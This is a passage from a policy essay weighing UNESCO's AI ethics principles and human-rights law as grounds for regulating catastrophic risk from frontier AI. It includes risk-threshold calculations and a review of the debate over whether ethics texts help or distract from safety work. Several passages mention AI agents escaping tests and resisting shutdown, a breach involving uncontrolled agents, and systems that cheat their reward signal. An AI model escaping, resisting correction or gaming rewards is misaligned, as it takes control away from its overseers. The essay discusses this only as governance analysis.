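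Sabq lists risk management among the themes of the forum, along with education, justice, work, culture, languages and privacy, but not frontier models. With more than 100 sessions and workshops, some speakers may well have discussed them. The training programme could matter more than the forum in the long run if its syllabus teaches officials to assess the leading models, which most countries still cannot do. Officials who learn only how to buy and use AI responsibly will make better purchasing decisions, but will still have to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do.

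## Can rights, fairness, inclusion and sustainability ground rules on catastrophic risk?

UNESCO's Director-General wants to keep AI under control through ethical, inclusive and fair governance. This works only if principles that UNESCO's members adopted mainly to address everyday harms can also justify rules against catastrophic ones. Rights, sustainability, fairness and inclusion each give governments some reason to prevent a catastrophe. These reasons vary in strength, and human rights provide the one with the firmest basis in law.

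### What the right to life requires

Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's right to life. The Recommendation's preamble lists the Covenant, and paragraph 42 says states should protect human rights in line with their existing obligations, including with respect to AI actors in their territory. A state that ignored all of UNESCO's voluntary advice would still have its duties under the treaty.

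The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interpreted Article 6 in 2018. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* is not itself a treaty, but it supplies most of the steps of an argument about frontier AI:

1. States must exercise due diligence to protect people's lives against private companies as well as against officials (paragraph 7 of the comment).
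2. This duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies (7).
3. States must adopt any appropriate laws or other measures against such threats (18).
4. They must also regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad (22).

If a catastrophe caused by frontier AI is reasonably foreseeable, a state that hosts a frontier company has a duty to people everywhere to regulate that company. The duty to people abroad is the least settled part. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the Committee's reading of jurisdiction arguably expands the usual one. A government could reject that reading and accept duties only to its own residents. This would matter less than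 usual, because a global catastrophe would also threaten those residents.

The Committee has also considered dangers on this scale. It regards the use of weapons of mass destruction as incompatible with the right to life, and it requires states to prevent terrorists and other private groups from acquiring them (66). That duty is relevant to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Committee holds that nobody should develop autonomous weapons without first establishing that their use conforms with Article 6 (65). This requirement is a fairly close precedent for frontier AI because it applies before anyone uses the system, but it covers only weapons.

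The argument depends mostly on whether the catastrophe is foreseeable. After the breach of Hugging Face and the UN Scientific Panel's brief, a government can hardly claim it was not warned about uncontrolled agents. But it could foresee that an agent may escape from a test without foreseeing that one will kill millions of people. The Committee also expects only reasonable measures that do not place disproportionate burdens on states (21). The right to life is therefore a good basis for compulsory testing, incident reporting and inspection, but a much weaker one for banning frontier models outright.

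The Covenant binds only states that have ratified it. The United States has done so, but China, the other main home of frontier companies, had only signed it when the Committee adopted its comment.

### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that scientists disagree on the probability, and that most experts who warn of extinction do not consider it likely. But in a 2022 survey, more than a third of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

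Druzin and his co-authors rely on the precautionary principle, which says scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. They consider this a general principle of international law. If they are right, states have to apply it when they protect the right to life, and cannot wait for scientists to agree.

Precaution is the new part of this argument and also the weakest. If a threat is foreseeable, the Committee's own reasoning is enough to create a duty, so precaution is needed only for threats too uncertain to count as foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact content. They also rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", but the same could be said of many technologies, and no government can take precautions against all of them. A duty to take precautions must therefore require some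 minimum of evidence. The incidents of 2026 have provided a good deal of it, so the case for a legal duty depends less on precaution now than it did when the article appeared.

Druzin and colleagues also claim that existing rules deal only with narrower risks. This slightly understates the scope of European Union rules, which require providers of the most capable models to assess possible loss of control.

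### The High Commissioner's letter

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar argument to governments at the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He said he shared the fear of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety and for agreed red lines, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* reports that he did not explain what the risks were. A spokeswoman mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, which would be very serious but far short of extinction.

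His open letter of 14 September was more specific. He wrote that all human rights were at risk, including the rights to life, food and health, and that the change could be irreversible for generations to come. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* describes his main proposals:

- Companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe.
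- Independent experts should verify what AI agents can do, with access to the models, their documentation and the test environments.
- Companies should have to report serious incidents with agents, and an independent body should be able to investigate at once with full access.
- Identifiable humans should remain responsible for what agents do, and AI systems should have no legal personality.

Only the last of these is already in the Recommendation. The others are much more specific than its safety provisions, and an outsider could check whether a government had adopted them. The proposal on investigations would have changed the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, where the outside researchers depended on OpenAI for access.

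Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Türk welcomed the industry's own efforts but called them "nowhere near sufficient", and that he assigned "a particular obligation" to the few states that host frontier companies. A letter cannot force those states to act, but it makes it harder for them to treat catastrophic risk as outside human rights.

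The demand for cast-iron guarantees goes too far if taken literally. The co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel has said that science cannot currently offer such a guarantee, so governments could meet the demand only by stopping frontier development. Türk did not ask for that in his letter, and his proposals there are much closer to the reasonable measures that the Human Rights Committee requires.

### Victims and remedies

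The main objection to relying on rights law is that it is usually enforced through claims by people who have been wronged. The Committee requires states to provide remedies and reparation to victims, and to let the next of kin take part in the investigation of a death (4, 28). After a fatal factory explosion, for example, a worker's widow can present evidence and receive compensation. This process would be impossible after human extinction because no claimants or courts would remain.

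Bringing a claim before any harm occurs would also be difficult. When someone resists deportation because of a risk to life, the Committee requires the risk to be personal, and general conditions in the other country are not enough except in the most extreme cases (30). This rule concerns deportation, but a person who sued over a frontier model could face a similar difficulty, since the model would put her at no greater risk than anyone else. She could reply that a risk of human extinction should qualify as one of the most extreme cases.

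This objection is sound about who can enforce the duty, but the duty still exists. A state can violate Article 6 before anyone has died. States must also investigate when potentially lethal force seriously endangered life, even if nobody was killed (27). Human rights officials have also begun to look beyond individual victims. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises a June 2026 report from Türk's office, which recommends that states look for systemic, group-based and cumulative harms from AI.

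Governments that want to protect the right to life against catastrophe therefore can't rely on victims to enforce it. They need something like a nuclear inspectorate, which can shut down a faulty reactor without waiting for a victim to complain.

### Future generations

The argument from sustainability can support rules on catastrophic risk even when no victim can be identified. One objective of the Recommendation is to safeguard "the interests of present and future generations" (paragraph 8(c)). In the preamble, UNESCO also notes its 1997 Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. A government that takes this objective seriously has a strong reason to prevent human extinction, which would harm later generations more than any amount of pollution.

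Paragraph 8(c) applies most clearly to lasting human disempowerment, a danger that receives less attention than extinction. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist have interests to safeguard. The Recommendation does not settle this question. It does not arise for disempowerment, because the people who suffered from it would exist. They would be born into a world their ancestors had lost control of, and might have no way to regain control.

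It is less clear what a government should do about that danger. Under paragraph 31, sustainability covers many human, social, economic and environmental goals, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and survival has no special rank among them. An official who wanted faster AI development could also appeal to future generations, who would benefit from any cures that AI helped to find. If development slows, people who are ill today may die waiting for those cures. But humanity as a whole can recover from the delay, because later generations can still develop them, whereas no generation can undo a catastrophe.

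### Is precaution only for the environment?

The precautionary principle appears in paragraph 86. Under that paragraph, states should ensure that AI actors favour methods that use less data, energy and other resources. There should also be requirements for evidence that an AI application will have the intended effect, or that its safeguards can help justify using it. If nobody can provide this evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured", and AI should not be used where the damage to the environment would be disproportionate.

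The paragraph is in the policy area on environment and ecosystems, and it begins and ends with environmental concerns. Paragraph 18 also links precaution to protecting the environment. The drafters were therefore probably thinking about how much energy large models use, not the risk that one could help start a pandemic.

The wording supports a broader reading, however. The demand for evidence applies to AI applications in general, not only to their environmental effects. The final clause adds a special consequence for environmental damage, which suggests that precaution also applies to other damage. On this reading, a company that could not show that its safeguards against misuse worked would have to hold back the model. A government could reasonably adopt this reading, but it would have trouble persuading another government that the text requires it.

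The broader reading would also put the burden of proof on the developer, which makes it stricter than the version of the principle Druzin and colleagues rely on. In their version, uncertainty doesn't excuse a government from acting, but the government still has to decide what to do. Under paragraph 86, the lack of evidence is itself a reason to hold back. Medicine works similarly. Türk told UN News (2026) that drug companies may have to test a product for a long time to identify its risks before it goes on sale.

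Outside the Recommendation, precaution already extends beyond the environment. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Türk's office recommends that states refrain from or prohibit using AI in areas such as policing, border control and the military where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. Like the Recommendation, this advice focuses on how AI is used, so it would do little about a model that escaped during a test. Türk's call to limit recursive self-improvement suits frontier AI better because it applies precaution to how companies develop models.

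### Fairness

A few companies choose how much catastrophic risk to take, and everyone else bears it. A company's shareholders may become very rich if it succeeds, but a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would die alongside them in a catastrophe. In his letter, Türk wrote that no company should be able to decide "by itself which risks the world must accept". He also lamented that humanity relied almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*.

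The preamble to UNESCO's Recommendation supports this complaint. It states that no country and no person should be left behind, "either by having fair access" to AI and its benefits or in "protection against their negative implications". Fairness therefore covers both risks and benefits, but the numbered paragraphs discuss the benefits at much greater length. Under paragraph 28, for example, the most technologically advanced countries owe the least advanced solidarity in sharing the benefits of AI, but the paragraph does not mention sharing decisions about danger.

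A catastrophe that killed everyone would affect everyone equally, so a rule against discrimination would not cover it. The risk is unfair because so few people choose it and profit from it. A government could therefore share the gains more fairly by taxing AI companies and giving the money to poor countries, but this would not make anyone safer. Fairness is a good reason to take the decision away from the companies, but it does not determine how much risk would be acceptable if the gains were shared equally.

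### When access conflicts with safety

UNESCO's fairness provisions can also conflict with safety measures. Under paragraph 28, the benefits of AI should be "available and accessible to all", and states should ensure that people can take part in developing AI. Under paragraph 30, countries should narrow gaps in access to technology and in the quality of that access. If a company limited its most capable model to selected customers in rich countries for safety reasons, a government elsewhere could object on both grounds. It could also argue that the selection had a discriminatory outcome, contrary to paragraph 29.

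This objection is serious because restrictions can protect a company's market position as well as the public. One answer is that people can benefit from a technology without having access to it, as they benefit from a vaccine without a sample of the virus. A trusted team could use a restricted model to repair the network of a hospital in Nairobi, for example, without the hospital needing the model.

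This does not fully resolve the conflict, since paragraph 28 also calls for participation, and a country that only receives repairs still depends on whoever sends them. A fairer arrangement would choose trusted users for their competence and security and include some from every region. Some inequality would remain, because even a fair process has to exclude almost everybody from unrestricted use of a model that can help kill millions of people.

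### Whose consent counts?

Inclusion gives people another reason to object to catastrophic risk, because nobody consulted them about it. Under paragraph 47, a wide range of groups should take part throughout an AI system's life, including youth and children's groups. The preamble also includes respect for the wish of some people "not to take part in all technological developments". People can at least partly opt out of most technologies, for example by not buying a voice assistant, but they cannot opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

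Consent can make a risk acceptable, as when a patient agrees to a dangerous operation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the consent of the people affected among the criteria that organisations use to accept risks, alongside numerical limits and the use of the best available technology. But individual consent is impossible for a risk to the whole world. If everyone had a veto, one refusal would stop all frontier development, and someone who needed a new medicine that this development could produce might equally object to being denied it.

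Consent therefore has to be collective, and in practice governments give it on behalf of their people. This is still much better than a company's board deciding alone. Governments can also consult the public about a specific limit, as the US nuclear regulator did in the 1980s. The governments of countries without an AI industry should have a say too, since their people bear the same risk. Türk named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum for broadening participation in these decisions.

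No procedure can include everyone. Türk wrote that the generation now entering adulthood would inherit the consequences of today's decisions without having a say in them, and people not yet born have even less influence. Inclusion can make a decision about risk more legitimate, but a well-informed majority could still consent to a very high risk, for instance because it hoped for rapid growth.

### A 1% risk of extinction

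A numerical example shows how arguments from rights and from expected harm lead to different conclusions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that frontier AI carries a 1% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If that risk is spread evenly over the decade, each person has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this way each year.

According to Koessler and colleagues, UK regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public from a nuclear plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of the plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The assumed risk from AI is ten times the upper limit.

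The table shows how the result changes with the assumption. Expected deaths are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability, based on a world population of 8 billion.

| Assumed chance per decade | Risk to each person per year | Compared with the UK nuclear limit | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 95 | About 100 times higher | 84 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher | 8 million |
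| 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 | At the limit | 800,000 |
| 0.001% | About 1 in 1 million | 100 times lower | 8,000 |

Some people in the industry would consider 1% too low. The Straits Times quotes an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This is one person's judgement, and there are no past human extinctions to check it against.

Someone who reasons from rights considers the risk to each person separately. The nuclear regulator would not allow a plant to expose its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, however much cheap electricity it produced for others, and it is hard to see why an AI company should be allowed to do so. At an assumed risk of 1%, the state would therefore have to intervene, however large the total benefit. But the 1 in 1,000 limit comes from nuclear regulation, and the Human Rights Committee does not give a figure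 for tolerable risk.

Someone who reasons from expected harm compares total expected deaths with the benefits. Eight million expected deaths a year would justify enormous spending on safety. But suppose the same AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine, and no safer way to do so existed. If only people alive today counted, the calculation would favour going ahead, even though each of them faced ten times the permitted risk.

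Including future generations reverses that result, because extinction would also prevent every later life. But if the calculation includes enough future people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction could outweigh any benefit to people alive today, and governments would have to forbid almost everything. To get a usable answer, a government has to decide how much weight to give these possible people, and paragraph 8(c) gives no guidance on how much.

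The comparison with nuclear power also understates the problem. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century. A country might accept this for the neighbours of one plant, because the rest of the population would survive an accident and could learn from it. The same limit would be very lenient for human extinction. People who reason from rights and look only at each individual's chance of death would miss this difference, which is where concern for future generations adds most.

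### From a tolerable risk to a technical threshold

Even if all governments agreed on a limit, engineers could not use it directly. Suppose the limit for AI as a whole was a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. It would first have to be divided among companies, because if five companies could each take that risk, the total would be almost 1 in 2,000. A nuclear plant can have its own limit because its accidents mostly threaten the surrounding area, but every frontier model could contribute to the same global catastrophe.

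A company would then have to estimate the risk from its own AI model. For this, Koessler and colleagues recommend a risk model, which traces the possible paths from the AI model's abilities to the final harm. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping in a given year, an escaped agent has a 1 in 100 chance of resisting every attempt to stop it, and one that can't be stopped has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which is well within the limit. If the chance that it resists being stopped is instead 1 in 10, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and this one AI model uses up the whole limit.

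Nobody has the evidence to choose between these two figures. US aviation rules can set a limit as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours because airlines and aircraft makers have a long record of flights to draw on. Without such a record for AI, a company that wanted to release its model could pick the more convenient number. Koessler and colleagues accept that a limit on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

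They therefore recommend that companies define an acceptable level of risk and use it to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test, when deciding whether to release a model. If a company later learns that escaped agents are harder to stop than it had assumed, it can lower the capability threshold without changing the level of risk society accepts.

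Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define the acceptable level of risk. In 2024, they found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm but lets the company's leaders judge what likelihood is acceptable.

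## Are ethics instruments a foundation for safety governance or a distraction from it?

Before regulators can decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, governments have to agree that the decision belongs to them. UNESCO's members have already agreed on one text about AI, the Recommendation. Some people see texts of this kind as a foundation that gives later safety rules legitimacy, shared terms and officials who know the subject, while others see them as a distraction that takes up diplomats' time and lets governments appear to act. The critics discussed here wrote about ethics principles in general or about a summit declaration, not about the Recommendation, so applying their arguments to UNESCO requires some care.

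### Why an ethics text might help

The most obvious advantage of the Recommendation is the number of governments behind it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count 194 member states in UNESCO. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, had 16 signatory countries as of July 2025, none of them from the "Global Majority", the paper's term for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Rules on frontier models will restrict what people in these countries can use, so their governments are more likely to accept such rules if they helped negotiate the principles behind them.

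The Recommendation has also led to some institution-building in Latin America and the Caribbean. In October 2023, governments in the region issued the Santiago Declaration, which adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles. They also created a working group, led by Chile, to plan a regional intergovernmental council on AI, and a second summit followed in Uruguay a year later. But as Okolo and Raji point out, the declaration does not sort risks into categories, unlike the EU's AI Act. Governments that borrow UNESCO's principles get a principle of human oversight but no concept of a capability threshold, because the Recommendation has none.

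Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that people with different worries could cooperate through what constitutional law calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, a law might require AI developers to report serious failures. A discrimination lawyer could support it to learn about programs that reject women, and a security researcher could support it to learn about agents that escape from tests. They wouldn't have to agree on which danger is worse. In a summary of their paper for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas argue that such collaboration was key to the policy success of earlier groups of experts.

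The approach works as long as both sides want the same measure. Halting the training of a dangerous model does nothing for the rejected job applicant, and UNESCO's provisions on access could even be grounds for opposing it. This kind of agreement is therefore hardest to get on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk.

UNESCO's training and country assessments can also supply part of what a safety regulator needs, though not the technical part. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) criticise the division of the debate into near-term and long-term camps, and argue that policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. For example, an official who audits hiring software learns to demand documents from a company and recognise evasive answers, skills she would also need to inspect a frontier developer.

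### Why it might get in the way

The complaint about diplomats' time is weaker than it seems. UNESCO's members spent two years on the Recommendation, but this did not delay a treaty on frontier AI, because governments were not negotiating one in 2021. The time matters more now, because a minister at an ethics forum could be discussing dangerous models instead. Yet 22 countries issued their declaration on human control in the same month as the Riyadh forum, so the forum evidently did not stop governments from discussing the subject elsewhere.

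The complaint about appearances is more serious. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made it in 2019 after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He and a colleague had drafted a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including social scoring by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. The group, in which industry was strongly represented, softened these prohibitions into concerns. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing" and argued that companies encourage ethical debates to delay regulation.

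Later events support both sides. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring and refers to the expert group's principles in its preamble, so a voluntary text preceded a binding law on one of Metzinger's own subjects. But the Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations as the new models appeared. The ethics guidelines therefore had less influence on the part of the Act that matters most for frontier risk than on the ban on social scoring.

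Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, gave a more general reason for doubt in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He noticed that many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, and asked whether they could work as well in AI as they do in medicine. He found four differences:

- Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe her a duty, while AI developers also serve their employer's commercial interests.
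- Medicine has a long professional history with established norms, and AI development does not.
- Hospitals have tried and tested ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees.
- A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence or face a court, but an AI developer rarely faces anything similar.

All four apply to frontier companies. An engineer who trains a model with dangerous capabilities has no professional body to report to and no licence to lose. The ethical impact assessment partly supplies the missing method, but it does not require anyone to act on the answers. Mittelstadt's argument fits the Recommendation less well in one respect, because he was mainly concerned with principles that developers adopt for themselves, while UNESCO's text mainly addresses states, which can create the missing penalties if they want to.

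Later authors disagreed about whether principles are still useful in light of this criticism. Luke Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), dismissed them as meaningless, isolated and toothless. Elizabeth Seger replied to such criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that principles are a poor starting point for writing detailed rules, but argued that they can still influence the culture in which people develop AI. This is plausible, and culture matters for safety because a cautious engineer may report a strange test result that a colleague would ignore. But management can override that culture when a competitor is about to release a better model, and relying on culture is most dangerous when the risk is catastrophic.

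### The opposite charge

Critics have also long complained that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called the focus on superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If these critics are right, UNESCO should be wary of taking up frontier risk, because doing so could weaken its work on bias and inequality.

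*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a more moderate version from a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but it accepted that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The article adds an objection from the global South. Disinformation campaigns had done damage in Kenya before today's language models existed, and the article quotes a criticism of rich countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". This is a fair complaint about whose fears receive attention, but a less convincing reason to ignore catastrophic risk, since poor countries would also suffer from a pandemic or a global cyberattack, probably with fewer means to cope.

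*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. This is the right question, but it does not refute the charge of distraction, because people can care about both in principle and still neglect one.

The charge depends on a causal chain that its supporters do not always spell out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out some of the links. Talk of existential risk (human extinction or permanent collapse) would first have to increase hype and investment in AI, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. As a simpler explanation for the first link, the paper suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then caused the worry. It concedes that technology executives who argue for regulating themselves could distract from current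 harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent.

### Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

At least one link in this chain can be tested by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

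The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the existential headlines differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the many tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
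| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If warnings of catastrophe distracted people, most numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi designed the third study partly to check such results, and the fall did not reappear in its larger sample. The study's published figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

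This is good evidence about individual readers but much weaker evidence about governments, because people can add a new worry without giving up an old one, whereas a ministry has a fixed budget and limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly finds that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people read a few headlines, and years of alarming news might have a different effect.

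The experiments also do not show whether ethics texts distract from safety. To find out, researchers would have to test whether reading about bias or job losses makes people less worried about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, so their data could help answer the question, but their article does not report such a test. Even a clear result would apply to newspaper readers, not to diplomats who have spent a week negotiating a text on inclusion.

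Ethics instruments may help safety governance rather than distract from it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They report that people become more concerned about AI when messages deal with nearby harms, such as job losses, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If that is right, UNESCO's usual subjects may be a better way to win support for regulation than warnings of extinction. But someone who worries about her job may want retraining or a tax on automation, and she would need a further argument to take an interest in limits on a model's hacking ability.

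### If AI is a normal technology

UNESCO's emphasis would be about right if catastrophic risk were small or if ordinary institutions could handle it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, come close to this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, because businesses and public services had to reorganise first. They do not mean that AI is harmless. They expect similar delays for AI, particularly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and think this leaves time for laws and institutions to adapt.

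Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience than restrict powerful AI to a few developers. A resilient society can absorb harm and recover from it, for example by having hospitals that repair their software quickly and keep backups. They fear that strict controls on who may build advanced models would concentrate power and leave society with a few points of failure. Their view supports UNESCO's attention to how people use AI, to inequality and to public institutions.

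The breach of Hugging Face partly fits this picture, since the company's own defences stopped the attack. But slow adoption offered no protection, because the agents did the damage during a test, before any business or ministry had adopted them. Resilience is also limited, because a society cannot recover from extinction.

Even if one accepts the whole argument, the Recommendation would need additions. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, support incident reporting, but UNESCO's text sets no deadline for it.

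### From present harms to catastrophe

Seth Baum, who recorded Crawford's complaint, later called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they cooperate because of their common interest in AI (*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and questions whether their subjects are separate (*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

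Her main example is set around 2040. Manipulated media have destroyed public trust, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too weak and suspicious to organise a common response. In a healthy society, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

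This argument gives UNESCO's work a direct role in preventing catastrophe, because UNESCO's policy areas cover information, labour, rights and most of the other conditions in the story. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. The paper is presented as a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later research.

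Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. This is a reason to think a collapse might be global, but not that the survivors could never rebuild, and her definition counts a collapse as existential only if it is permanent. Her argument is much stronger as an account of catastrophic risk in the wider sense.

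It could also make every AI problem seem existential, which would leave governments unable to set priorities. Kasirzadeh limits the claim to "critically significant" social risks but leaves others to determine the critical thresholds. A single biased hiring program would presumably fall well below them, but an error in software that decides benefits for a whole country might not, especially if it made millions of people distrust their government.

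Kasirzadeh does not think work on present harms could replace safety rules. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risk, she proposes central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and coordinated emergency responses. UNESCO's country assessments could contribute something to the network, but its Recommendation offers very little towards the central controls.

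The research literature also shows that safety and ethics overlap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety, selected from almost 2,800 search results, and sorts them by the risks they address. The largest group deals with "noise and outliers", such as the mistakes a system makes when its data are mislabelled or unusual. Others deal with adversarial attacks, poor monitoring or privacy. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the engineering tradition of making aircraft and medicines safe. They worry that equating it with existential risk puts off researchers and members of the public who do not share that fear.

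The review shows convincingly that the field is broad, but some of the breadth comes from its method. The search included papers on "robust" AI as well as "safe" and "aligned" AI, and work on robustness is often about noisy data. It favoured peer-reviewed research and left out the online forums that host much of the discussion about loss of control. It also ended in November 2023, long before the agents of 2026. The smallest group of papers covers "undesirable behaviour", which includes systems that resist correction or cheat their reward signal. A government could therefore read the review as a warning that researchers had done relatively little on the problem that later appeared at OpenAI.

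### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 is the best test so far of whether ethics displaces safety in diplomacy. The first two summits in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, focused on severe risks from frontier models. The French hosts chose a broader agenda. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) names six priorities, including access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. It acknowledges UNESCO's Recommendation as one of several existing initiatives, and UNESCO is a signatory.

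Safety has a small place in the statement, as one item in a long list of questions for "global reflection". The signatories commend the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promise to keep addressing is to information integrity. They do not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of control or thresholds. The omission of thresholds is striking, given the intentions governments had declared in Seoul. The companies that made commitments in Seoul had also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so Paris was the natural occasion to examine them.

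Fifty-seven states signed the declaration, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told the BBC it was hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged the country's standing.

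The British objection only partly supports the distraction argument. Britain objected to an omission from the text, which fits the argument, but the missing subject was national security. A government can care a great deal about foreign hackers without caring much about AI agents that escape their developers' control.

The United States gave no official reasons for its refusal, but the Law Gazette reported that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Vice-President JD Vance said in his speech that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and he attacked burdensome regulation. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, many observers suspected that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion also played a part. A stronger passage on frontier risk would probably not have won him over.

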